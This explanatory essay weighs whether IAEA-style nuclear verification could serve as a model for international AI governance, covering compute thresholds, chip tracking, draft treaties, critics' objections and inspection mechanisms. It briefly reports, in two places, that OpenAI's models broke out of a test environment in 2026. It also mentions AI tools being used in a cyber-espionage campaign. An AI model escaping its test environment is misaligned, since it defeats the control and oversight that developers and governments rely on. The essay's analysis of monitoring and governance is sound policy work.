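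The US government has refused to support any of this. The day before the Security Council session, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. A week later, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In early October, Trump also turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

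The refusal is not quite total. The White House agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. But he also calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants to keep export controls on China. Even the most prominent advocate of pacing, then, is not asking for the kind of treaty that the designs below would need.

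### Baker's argument from the nuclear record

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) predates these calls and makes the most careful case for learning from nuclear verification. It examines three kinds of agreement: non-proliferation treaties, which the IAEA verifies; limits on US and Soviet (later Russian) weapons, which the two sides verified themselves; and bans on nuclear tests, which a network of about 300 sensor stations helps to monitor. In each category, the strongest system in wide use had no known major failure. These systems detected all of the few known attempts at serious violations. The failures occurred under weaker earlier systems, especially the pre-1990s safeguards, which missed secret facilities.

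Baker then looked only at the training of AI models on large numbers of specialised chips, and only at checks by mechanisms built into those chips. For each obstacle, he asked whether nuclear arms control had coped with something as hard. He counted an obstacle as manageable if a nuclear arms control system had faced a similar or greater one and states had still adopted that system successfully.

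One obstacle is secrecy. States might have to disclose the locations of their data centres, but nearly all states have told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the two superpowers even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Inspectors near the chips might also learn commercial or military secrets. Baker thinks this risk would become manageable only if engineers found ways to check a chip without exposing its data and software.

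Baker roughly estimates that inspections confined to data centres that do compute-intensive AI development would cost at most about as much as those that states accept for non-proliferation, counting both funding and interruptions to work. The estimate assumes that developers could not get round the rules by using consumer chips. Making special chips and running the checks on them would cost extra, and Baker says only that research could "theoretically" bring this cost down far enough.

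The last obstacle is that no inspectorate for AI exists, so there are no legal powers or established practices to build on. The nuclear history is encouraging because every strong system grew out of a weaker one. Safeguards covered research reactors before they covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers let inspectors check intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

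Baker therefore calls for two preparations. Engineers need to develop secure, affordable ways to verify hardware without exposing secrets. Governments need to set up a limited verification system early, with powers they could extend quickly if they later wanted a stronger one. He argues that these two steps would reduce the foreseeable problems to a scale that nuclear arms control has handled.

The argument is conditional, and most of the conditions are still unmet. The clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems, because undetected violations would remain unknown and there were few attempted violations to detect. A state with a weapons programme can also decline an Additional Protocol, so the strongest safeguards apply mostly to states willing to accept them. Considering the obstacles separately overlooks the chance that several manageable ones could together prevent a treaty. Baker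 notes that governments were likely to put up with less for AI than for nuclear weapons because they gave AI security a lower priority, though he expected this to change as the risks became more pressing. The study establishes the narrower point that sceptics cannot dismiss AI inspections merely because they would be intrusive, since states have accepted very intrusive inspections before.

### Two designs

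The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned for years that superintelligence could kill everyone, has drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the coalition stop the most dangerous development until researchers have learned to make it safe, which could take decades. The two countries would form an Executive Council, to which they could add others, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks.

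The draft would make training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP illegal everywhere. For runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a developer would need the coalition's approval and would have to accept monitoring. Smaller runs would require neither approval nor monitoring. These figures are examples, but they are strict. The imaginary run of 10,000 chips for 100 days, at about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, would be 86 times the legal limit and would cross it after about 28 hours.

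To enforce the limits, the coalition would first have to find the world's AI chips. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would search for existing chips using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and challenge inspections (inspections of suspicious sites). New chips are easier to track because few companies are involved in making them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

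The limit of 16 chips fits the thresholds fairly well. An H100 performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Sixteen running nonstop would need about two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so an unmonitored owner could hardly do a forbidden run by accident or on impulse. But they would pass 10<sup>22</sup> in about a week, so the chip limit alone does little to stop people from doing medium-sized runs without approval.

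Inspectors would have ongoing physical access to the monitored facilities and would check whether the chips were running existing models, which the coalition would allow, or training new ones. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will later do much of this checking, reducing the need for intrusive visits. The United States and China would also verify each other's compliance independently, because neither is likely to rely on a common inspectorate alone.

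Better algorithms could let a developer make a more dangerous model without using more compute, so the draft also restricts research. The coalition would ban work that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, and would check compliance by interviewing researchers and encouraging whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would confirm that developers used only approved methods in medium-sized training runs. Countries outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, and the coalition could impose sanctions, or take stronger measures, against anyone who continued the restricted work.

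*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments stop training runs above a threshold. The proposal is modelled partly on the NPT and the IAEA. It gives 10<sup>25</sup> operations as an example of a first ceiling, which expert panels would revise as algorithms improved.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would build the technical controls into the chips themselves. A chip could have a built-in cap on operations, need a licence to keep working, or connect only to a fixed set of other chips, which would prevent owners from assembling a large cluster. Other measures would make chips traceable through a global register, records of each change of owner, and identity checks on buyers like those banks carry out. The legal measures are export controls and limits on production. They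 compare the arrangement to taxation, where legislators define what people owe, employers withhold some of it before anyone can spend it, and auditors look for evasion afterwards.

Most parts of the two designs have a counterpart in nuclear safeguards.

| Nuclear safeguards | MIRI draft | Pause Button |
|---|---|---|
| Significant quantity | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (banned) and 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP (monitored) | A ceiling such as 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which experts revise |
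| Initial report and inventory | Search for existing chips, with mandatory reporting | Global register of chips |
| Reports of stock changes | Tracking of new chips from the factory | Ownership records and checks on buyers |
| Declared facilities | Monitored facilities for more than 16 H100-equivalents | Fixed sets of chips |
| Seals and cameras | On-chip mechanisms, once they are ready | Caps and licences in the hardware |
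| Routine inspections | Continuing physical access | Audits and reviews of compute logs |
| Search for undeclared activities | Intelligence, power data, challenge inspections, whistleblowers | Audits of the supply chain |
| NPT rule on nuclear exports | Export controls against states outside the agreement | Export controls and production limits |
| Board of Governors | Executive Council led by the United States and China | No direct counterpart |

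Some of these parallels are inexact. A significant quantity is a target for detection, and a state may own tonnes of plutonium if it accounts for the material, whereas the FLOP thresholds limit what anyone may do. A seal shows that someone has opened a container but cannot keep it shut, while a cap on a chip is meant to prevent the forbidden run. The Additional Protocol requires states to declare research on the nuclear fuel cycle but does not forbid any of it.

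AI verification would also have to work faster than nuclear safeguards, because a large cluster can cross a FLOP threshold in about a day. The monthly checks that the IAEA aims for with plutonium would be far too slow, which is a good reason for the continuing access that MIRI proposes and for automatic controls.

The MIRI draft differs most from the NPT in that the two leading AI powers would accept the limits first, unlike the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states. That would remove the unfairness many states resent in the NPT, but the agreement would depend on the two governments with the most to give up.

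Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and that their plan would be technically sufficient today but less effective as AI advances. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the hardware controls are not ready. The Pause Button takes most of its mechanisms from earlier MIRI research, so the two designs do not independently confirm each other. Both designs also depend on counting chips reliably, and whether anyone can do that is a separate question. The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn object that nuclear non-proliferation is the wrong model for AI.

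### How much could be verified, and when

Harack and colleagues asked more generally which AI agreements states could verify, and they chose assumptions that make verification harder. They assumed that developers could spread a large training run over many data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small sites as well as large ones. They also assumed that algorithms would improve quickly and make each chip more capable. They expected armies and intelligence agencies to use AI for secret work, and future treaties to cover even that work in detail. A scheme that works under these assumptions should also work in easier conditions.

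Their main finding is that states could verify many agreements without any speculative technology. Some would need only existing hardware. Rules on how data centres develop and deploy AI would need a large investment, but the report judges them verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort. One such scheme would put simple, purpose-built verification devices in data centres and add a special data centre that both sides had checked, where computers could process sensitive evidence without revealing it. (How well that could protect secrets is a question of its own.)

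The second, less encouraging finding is that detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive uses, especially weapons, face technical and political barriers that may rule out agreement. The third is that near-term research and policy can improve the prospects by making verification cheaper and easing security concerns.

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious work? |
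|---|---|---|
| Sharing AI chips with another state | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A safeguards system depends on the fourth row, where the answer for today is no. This seems to conflict with MIRI's claim that its plan would be sufficient if implemented now, even though Aaron Scher worked on both documents. The explanation is probably that the two documents involve different tasks for inspectors. MIRI's plan would stop most large-scale training and put people beside the chips, which is a cruder task than confirming that a busy data centre is obeying detailed rules while keeping its secrets safe. A government that wants AI development to continue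 under supervision needs the harder kind of verification, so it will have to wait longer.

Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that leading labs could pass critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. If that is right, a five-year verification effort that began when the Oxford report appeared would finish too late, unless governments accepted the cruder version first and refined it later, much as Baker recommends.

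### Hardware, training and the safety of models

All of these designs verify hardware and aim to verify training. An inspector could learn where the chips are, whether anyone used them for a training run above the limit and, under the MIRI draft, whether a medium-sized run followed an approved method. These checks would not show whether the resulting model was safe.

Scher and colleagues argue that nobody, including a regulator or standards body, knows how to make advanced AI reliably share human values. They would rather prevent dangerous models than ask an authority to tell them apart from the others. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject safety tests as the main trigger for a pause because tests look for dangers that people have already thought of. They use compute as a proxy for risk because it is measurable, though they admit that it is indirect. Tests would still have a smaller role. If they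 showed that a new model matched the best existing ones with less compute, experts could lower the compute ceiling.

Compute is an imperfect proxy for a model's danger. Under the MIRI draft, a harmless model that needed 10<sup>25</sup> operations would be illegal, while a harmful one that needed 10<sup>21</sup> would not require approval. The draft is also meant to preserve access to current AI, so existing models would stay in use, and an inspector who found an unsafe one running in a monitored facility might have no violation to report.

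The authority OpenAI's leaders described in 2023, the licensing Bengio asked for, and the certifying body in the Toda proposal would all require assessing the models themselves.

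## The view that nuclear non-proliferation is the wrong model

Critics of "an IAEA for AI", few of whom want to leave AI ungoverned, object that the nuclear system works because of facts about uranium and plutonium that are not true of AI. Michael Horowitz, who directs Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn make the broadest version of this case in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

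### Three differences from nuclear technology

Nuclear fission matters to world politics mainly because of nuclear weapons. It supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy, and disputes over nuclear power soon become disputes over weapons. AI is useful in almost every field, and Horowitz and Kahn expect many of even its military uses to be for tasks such as decision support. They accept that a model might help an unskilled person make a weapon of mass destruction, though they are unsure how real the risk is. But they note that "we don't regulate advanced degrees like we do weapons", even though having more physics PhDs also makes such weapons easier to build.

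AI is harder to inspect than nuclear technology because it has more general uses. Many countries with nuclear power buy their fuel and have no need to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, so either activity stands out. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, find no such boundary in AI, because a system that helps scientists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. They overstate how clear the nuclear boundary is when they say that separating plutonium has no peaceful purpose, since Japan built its Rokkasho plant to recover plutonium for reactor fuel. Still, an inspector at Rokkasho knows which material to measure, while an inspector in a data centre could count every chip without learning whether the model was writing software or planning a cyberattack. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its programming assistant,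 Claude Code, to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of a spying campaign against about 30 targets, as Dodge and Hochberg (2026) recount in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*.

Horowitz and Kahn next argue that nuclear weapons and AI differ in excludability, meaning how far those who have something can keep others from getting it. Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without plutonium or enriched uranium. AI's nearest equivalent is the advanced chip, and they concede that its supply chain is narrow, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have moved chips to China despite tight controls, and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the chips they have, and anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it.

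The last difference is in strategic value. A state with one crude bomb is in a very different position from a state with none. Horowitz and Kahn wrote just after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's enrichment sites to keep it from getting a first bomb. They argue that AI is more like the aircraft carrier or the combustion engine, where a state's advantage depends on the quality of what it has. A bomb of 1945 design would still transform a small country's standing today, but GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, would do nothing for it. The bomb also gives the IAEA a natural unit, the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of nuclear material needed to make one. Nothing comparable happens when a training run passes 10<sup>24</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so whoever sets the threshold has to choose a number and keep changing it.

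### The export cartel

Horowitz and Kahn describe the non-proliferation regime as "essentially an export cartel on nuclear materials". Suppliers agree to sell only to states that use the materials for energy, not weapons. The cartel works only while its members control something that buyers cannot get elsewhere. Otherwise, when a seller refuses, it loses a sale and encourages the buyer to develop a substitute. On this view, export controls on AI can delay the spread of the technology but cannot stop it.

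Free models make the problem worse, because companies often publish the weights of models only slightly behind the best ones. If those are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, states have much less reason to stockpile controlled chips, and a cartel controlling the most advanced models would not affect most of the uses that matter.

The cartel and the inspectorate are separate institutions, however. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that export controls belong to states and arrangements such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their rules, not to the IAEA. The cartel gives states a reason to admit inspectors and limits the number of sensitive plants. But inspectors can measure homemade plutonium just as accurately as imported plutonium. If Horowitz and Kahn are right about chips, an AI inspectorate would have less to offer its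 members and more sites to inspect. That would seriously handicap inspection but not make it impossible.

Exclusion is also a matter of degree in the nuclear case, as Iraq's secret enrichment programme showed. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that exclusion is easier with AI. Each good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have 1 to 3.

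Critics of the nuclear model disagree about whether AI has an input that can be controlled. Horowitz and Kahn say it doesn't. Dodge and Hochberg consider chips, tools and talent real chokepoints, and want the United States and its allies to deny them to China. They cite estimates that the chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years, and say that Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument. Their main objection to the nuclear model is that China can't be trusted. They consider meaningful verification "almost impossible" against a hostile government, and think China would sign an AI treaty in order to cheat on it. Their position is consistent, because denying chips to a rival doesn't require its cooperation, whereas inspecting its data centres does.

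### A danger without an agreed definition

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, an article for the London think tank Chatham House, admire the IAEA's record. But they object that the nuclear system grew out of a danger that people had already seen at Hiroshima and Nagasaki and could quantify, whereas for AI they find "no hard scientific evidence of an existential and catastrophic risk". They fear that talk of extinction is drawing attention away from documented harms, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries. They add that nuclear materials leave measurable traces that can expose secret work, while software does not.

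Stewart (2023) argues in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that states will not act together until they agree on what the threat is and that it is credible. Nobody had yet established a credible path from AI to global catastrophe, so he would identify the paths before designing the controls.

Nuclear history suggests that even a shared fear is not enough to produce an international agreement. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works, including one that contrasts the NPT with the Baruch Plan. The plan was an American proposal, made soon after the Second World War, to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The NPT, which opened for signature 23 years after Hiroshima, became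 possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading.

Stewart also adds the role of private firms, according to Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*. Klyman and Piliero report that firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments built two. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of AI companies to a US president with sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, because one person can decide to release a model that others may then misuse on a huge scale.

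Private ownership is probably the weakest of these objections. Companies run many of the world's reactors, and the IAEA deals with their governments. Governments can also give AI companies orders. In June 2026, the United States temporarily shut foreign nationals out of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, a case that Sherman (2026) examines in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*. Sherman warns that controls on software and data have historically fared far worse than controls on physical goods. That problem would exist whoever owned the company, because once a developer has published a model's weights, neither the developer nor its government can recall them.

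### Regulators and standards bodies instead

The critics prefer to borrow from institutions that manage technologies already in wide use. Horowitz and Kahn name the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines; the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets standards for air travel; the International Telecommunication Union (ITU); and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. They argue that national or international bodies already govern almost every field in which people might use AI, from bank loans to weapons testing. In their view, governments could upgrade those bodies, and working on an "IAEA for AI" takes effort away from doing so.

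Under the FDA-like system that Afina and Lewis describe, a company would launch an AI product in stages, with audits and an assessment of the product's direct and indirect risks. The ITU appeals to them because its members regularly revise the radio rules at a world conference, which suits a fast-changing technology. They also propose a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to gather evidence about AI. Stewart wants an agreed definition of the danger, and this body might eventually supply one.

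Klyman and Piliero would regulate what states do with AI and worry less about who has it. In 2015, the American and Chinese presidents promised not to use cyberattacks to steal intellectual property, although neither could stop the other from acquiring the tools to do so. The US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement similarly restricted how ships behaved and required warning of dangerous manoeuvres. A similar agreement on AI could require warning of large training runs.

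Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts a patchwork of several overlapping institutions instead of a single agency. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, think governing AI at home is more urgent than any international framework.

These institutions suit products that companies openly put on the market. They work less well when the danger arises before release, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment. A regulator that waits for an application to launch might never see such a model. Having a standard also doesn't let rivals know whether the other side is following it. ICAO-style bodies can partly address this by monitoring whether each country enforces the rules, but as Belfield notes, they are not backed by a non-proliferation regime, while IAEA-style inspectors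 look at individual firms and facilities.

Under the FDA model, someone would also have to decide whether an AI system is safe enough to release, so critics who favour it are in effect asking for AI systems to be certified.

### Which objections reach beyond the IAEA

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) complain that people working on AI mix up two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that states' civilian programmes remain civilian. In arms control, states check that their rivals are respecting a limit both have accepted.

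The cartel argument applies only to the IAEA's kind of verification. The United States and the Soviet Union verified the INF Treaty even though each could build missiles without the other's help. Two AI powers that wanted to limit each other's training runs would not need to control anything the other lacked. They would need that kind of control only to keep third countries from continuing without them.

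AI's generality counts against any treaty that allows good uses of AI and forbids bad ones, because the hardware looks the same in either case. It counts much less against a limit on the size of training runs, which applies whatever the model is for. Similarly, inspectors cannot detect models by a physical signature, but chips and power stations are as physical as centrifuges. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) warns that because AI capabilities have no equivalent of nuclear material, an "IAEA for AI" could copy the agency's form without its means of verifying anything. This is a strong objection to an inspectorate for capabilities, but a weaker one to an inspectorate for hardware.

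A gradual increase in strategic value may make AI inspectors' work easier. If a tenth more computing power produces only a slightly better model, a state gains little from a small violation, and missing it does little harm. The IAEA, however, has to catch small diversions, because 8 kg of plutonium may be enough for a bomb.

Stewart's objection applies most broadly, because without some agreement about the danger, states have no reason to accept binding limits of any design. Panda and McKeon make the related point, from experience, that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political rather than technical.

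Hatz replies to the critics that a comparison can be useful even when the two cases are not closely similar, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a good defence of studying the IAEA, but it doesn't support copying it.

### The frontier and the threshold

Although AI is a general technology, its most advanced form can remain rare, and Belfield argues that international rules for frontier AI could focus on five to ten companies. He projects that by 2030 a leading training run could need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. Training is a physical process even though the finished model is intangible, and he compares monitoring a training run to monitoring enrichment. He admits that the case would be much weaker if larger runs stopped producing better models, if developers could spread training over many sites,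 or if algorithms improved enough.

Horowitz and Kahn would answer that slightly older models can do most of the harm. Both claims can be true, and which matters more depends on the danger. Checks on a few giant training runs would do almost nothing about fraud or biased lending, which a sector regulator is better placed to handle. They are much better suited to the risk that the next model will be dangerous in a way no earlier one was.

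The two sides are closer on superintelligence than they seem. Horowitz and Kahn accept that a breakthrough in superintelligence "could introduce a binary effect to AI" by giving its creator a lasting lead, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. The 2023 OpenAI proposal and the MIRI draft are both about superintelligence. If such a threshold exists, small violations near it would no longer be harmless, and inspectors would need something like the IAEA's sensitivity to small violations without knowing where the threshold was.

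### The critics' premises in 2026

Later events have most weakened the claim that nobody could point to a credible danger. Dodge and Hochberg describe Anthropic's disclosure in April 2026 that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. The OpenAI escape three months later gave governments a second specific example to discuss. Neither example establishes a path to human extinction, which is what Stewart asked for, and governments have so far agreed on little more than a US–Chinese hotline for AI incidents.

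Mythos is also some evidence against the idea that AI's value rises smoothly. Dodge and Hochberg think it gave one private firm more capacity for cyberattacks than any state has. But they also say that Anthropic, which gave selected defenders access first, had only delayed the spread of this ability. A lead that rivals can close is a large but ordinary advantage, unlike the lasting one that superintelligence might bring.

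Horowitz and Kahn also suggested that building larger models might stop producing significant gains, which would make chips a poor target for controls. That has not happened, and leading models improved quickly through 2026.

Their point about free models has grown stronger. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that Chinese and American companies are building powerful models and giving some of them away. Inspectors at the leading developers could therefore contain a dangerous capability only until a free model acquired it, unless the limits on training also covered less advanced developers.

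## The view that single safeguards tools transfer even if the agency does not

Some of the IAEA's many safeguards methods have little to do with uranium. A searchable collection of news reports, for example, could cover data centres about as well as reactors. Some researchers therefore consider whether each tool has a useful AI counterpart, which they can do without deciding whether the world needs a new agency. Critics of "an IAEA for AI", by contrast, mostly reject the agency as a whole because AI is unlike uranium.

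### Krawec's list of tools

Krawec (2026) made the most systematic attempt in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*. She listed 24 tools that the IAEA's safeguards department uses to evaluate states and looked for an equivalent of each in model development and in compute.

Krawec groups the tools by the agency's three sources of information: what states report, what inspectors find, and everything else. In her view, the system works because analysts compare the sources, so a false declaration may conflict with something an inspector measured or a journalist reported.

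She assesses each tool on four kinds of feasibility: technical (how complex it would be to build), institutional (whether one party could develop it alone or would need other countries), political (who would be willing and able to use it) and temporal (whether it could be running within about a year or would take much longer). Of the three tools she discusses at length, she rates one high, one medium and one low.

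The Open Source Information System, an internal IAEA database, receives the high rating. It searches the web for keywords about the nuclear fuel cycle and twice a day collects new articles, government publications, company announcements, social media posts and images. Software tags each item by country, facility and stage of the fuel cycle, and predicts how relevant it is. Analysts, each responsible for a set of countries, then confirm or discard the items and correct the tags, which takes them between five minutes and an hour a day. They use the results in the annual review of each country.

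An AI version would gather model announcements, research papers, patents, company disclosures and chip shipping information. Krawec thinks independent researchers could build it with funding, since the information is already public and they would not need permission from a government or a developer. They could also open it to everyone, which the IAEA does not do with its own version. She accepts that it would have gaps.

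Krawec gives a medium rating to the Voluntary Reporting Scheme, through which states tell the IAEA more than their agreements require. They may report shipping routes, exports of uranium ore concentrate, or transactions below the reporting threshold. They can also report monthly or quarterly where the Additional Protocol requires only an annual update.

AI developers already do something similar when they publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. Krawec would like them to add incidents, known misuse, participation in outside audits, and detailed results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Companies can stop reporting whenever they like, but she suggests that governments could encourage them to continue by warning that legislation might follow. Even so, the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025)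 states that self-reporting "does not replace the need for external oversight".

The physical inventory listing, which itemises the nuclear material behind each material balance, gets the low rating. Krawec's equivalent is a hardware inventory report, which would list the chips, processors, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems in a data centre. Companies would send it in confidence to a central authority, much as states send their declarations to the IAEA. She considers the idea sound, but no authority exists that could compel companies to report.

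### What the ratings measure

Krawec notes that the two tools she rates as easier are the two that do not involve measuring nuclear material. This limits what her ratings can show about the IAEA as a template, because journalists and investors also collect public information and read voluntary disclosures. Copying the IAEA's version of these tools would bring useful experience, such as a tested way of tagging items, but not the agency's particular strength in measuring material and comparing the result with accounting records.

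The hardware report has a low rating because nobody has authority over the companies, not because chips can't be counted. The three ratings follow how much cooperation each tool needs. The database needs none, voluntary reporting needs willing companies, and the hardware report needs somebody with power over them.

"Low" may be slightly too pessimistic. The IAEA also relies on governments to make power companies report. A government could pass a law requiring hardware reports from data centres on its territory without waiting for an international body. Rival governments would have no reason to trust those reports, but a future inspectorate would at least have records to start from.

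The ratings are also one author's judgement. Krawec doesn't explain how she combined the four tests into a single rating, and she reports no second assessor. She had given a talk on the IAEA's open-source work the year before, so she may know that tool's merits better than those of the other 23, or like it more. A high rating means that somebody could set the tool up soon, but it doesn't estimate how many violations the tool would reveal.

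### Who inspects in other treaties

The IAEA is only one source of tools. The Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University keeps a database of arms control agreements. In April 2026, it held an online research sprint in which more than 20 teams spent two days using the data to think about AI, according to its *AMC Data*. The work was quick, but it draws on more cases than a comparison with the IAEA alone.

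*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties dating from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. Under the INF Treaty, for instance, American inspectors spent thirteen years watching trucks leave a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time. These inspectors come from either a body the treaty creates or an existing one such as the IAEA.

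The team reasons that two states can inspect each other, but hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate. Governments also find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as politically motivated. The team concludes that a multilateral AI treaty would need its own inspectorate, and that history strongly supports creating one.

The support is weaker than the percentages suggest, because they count mechanisms rather than treaties and the numbers are small. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, uses the same 99 mechanisms and gives the raw figure for bilateral agreements, 58 out of 61. That leaves 38 multilateral mechanisms, of which about 18 rely on institutions and 20 on the parties themselves. So even multilateral mechanisms have left inspection to the parties slightly more often than to institutions.

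The stronger evidence for having an institution comes from how treaties deal with one state suspecting another of cheating. Chennery and colleagues found that institutions handle only 21 per cent of all mechanisms, but 9 of the 13 meant for challenging a suspected state. These figures describe what the treaties provide for, though, and some of the provisions have never been used.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also found that institutional inspectors use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors do. The IAEA, for example, uses cameras and seals. Institutions have a reason to invest in permanent equipment because they expect to watch the same sites for decades. However, the data include only about 21 institutional mechanisms, so reclassifying a few could change the ratio noticeably.

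The teams gave different advice from the same data. Chennery and colleagues would start with direct government oversight of AI labs and prepare for an international inspectorate in the longer term. A third team's paper, *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), scored the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100 using six factors, including the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. START I (58.69), New START (56.84) and the INF Treaty (53.74), all between Washington and Moscow, scored highest. The Biological Weapons Convention, which many more states have joined, scored 18.82.

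Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores mainly to political symmetry, since each superpower wanted strict checks on the other and could insist on them. They say multilateral settings produce weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is an exception in their own ranking. It had several parties and relied on IAEA inspectors, and it placed fourth with a score of 48.82. The scores also depend on weights the team chose.

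Their conclusion about what would transfer to AI is close to Krawec's, though their reasoning differs. They expect reporting duties and agreed triggers for inspections to be feasible for the most advanced models, but think deep access to systems or training data would be much harder to get and to justify.

### A monitoring network with an automatic trigger

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation that borrows from two others, rather than giving the IAEA extra work on AI.

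The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, is a useful precedent because its inspectors routinely visit private companies. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) records 200 industry inspections in 39 countries during 2025. Of these, 130 were at "other chemical production facilities", a category for plants that make ordinary organic chemicals but might be able to make more dangerous ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws another parallel between the convention's controls on precursors, the ingredients of chemical weapons, and the controls an AI agreement might place on chips.

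The other is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which is building a worldwide network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. The stations monitor the ground, oceans and air for waves from nuclear explosions, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. A data centre processes the readings and sends them to member states so they can reach their own conclusions.

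The proposed AI organisation would have three layers:

- A global monitoring network would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports and patterns in the use of cloud computing, along with readings that companies agree to send.
- Inspectors would visit sites when the network showed an anomaly or a member state asked, and would make routine visits to the most important facilities.
- A right of challenge would include an automatic trigger, so that an unusual pattern of computing could lead to an inspection without any state having to accuse another.

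The trigger is the most original part of the design, and it responds to a real weakness. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. Yet none has taken place, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and four colleagues. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think governments hold back when a great power backs the suspect. In March 2026 the OPCW's Director-General described allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war as a serious concern, but said the secretariat "has no authority to act on its own initiative".

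Inspections under the *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) also depend on one state accusing another, and they are harder to trigger. The accusing state must base its request on data from the treaty's monitoring network or on its own technical intelligence, and the inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 members of the Executive Council vote for it.

| Inspection | Who can start it | What can stop it |
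|---|---|---|
| IAEA special inspection | The agency | The state's refusal, although the Board can call for urgent action |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Any member state | A three-quarters vote against it in the Executive Council within 12 hours |
| Test-ban on-site inspection | Any member state | Fewer than 30 votes for it in the Executive Council |
| Proposed AI inspection | An automatic alarm, or a member state | Not yet settled |

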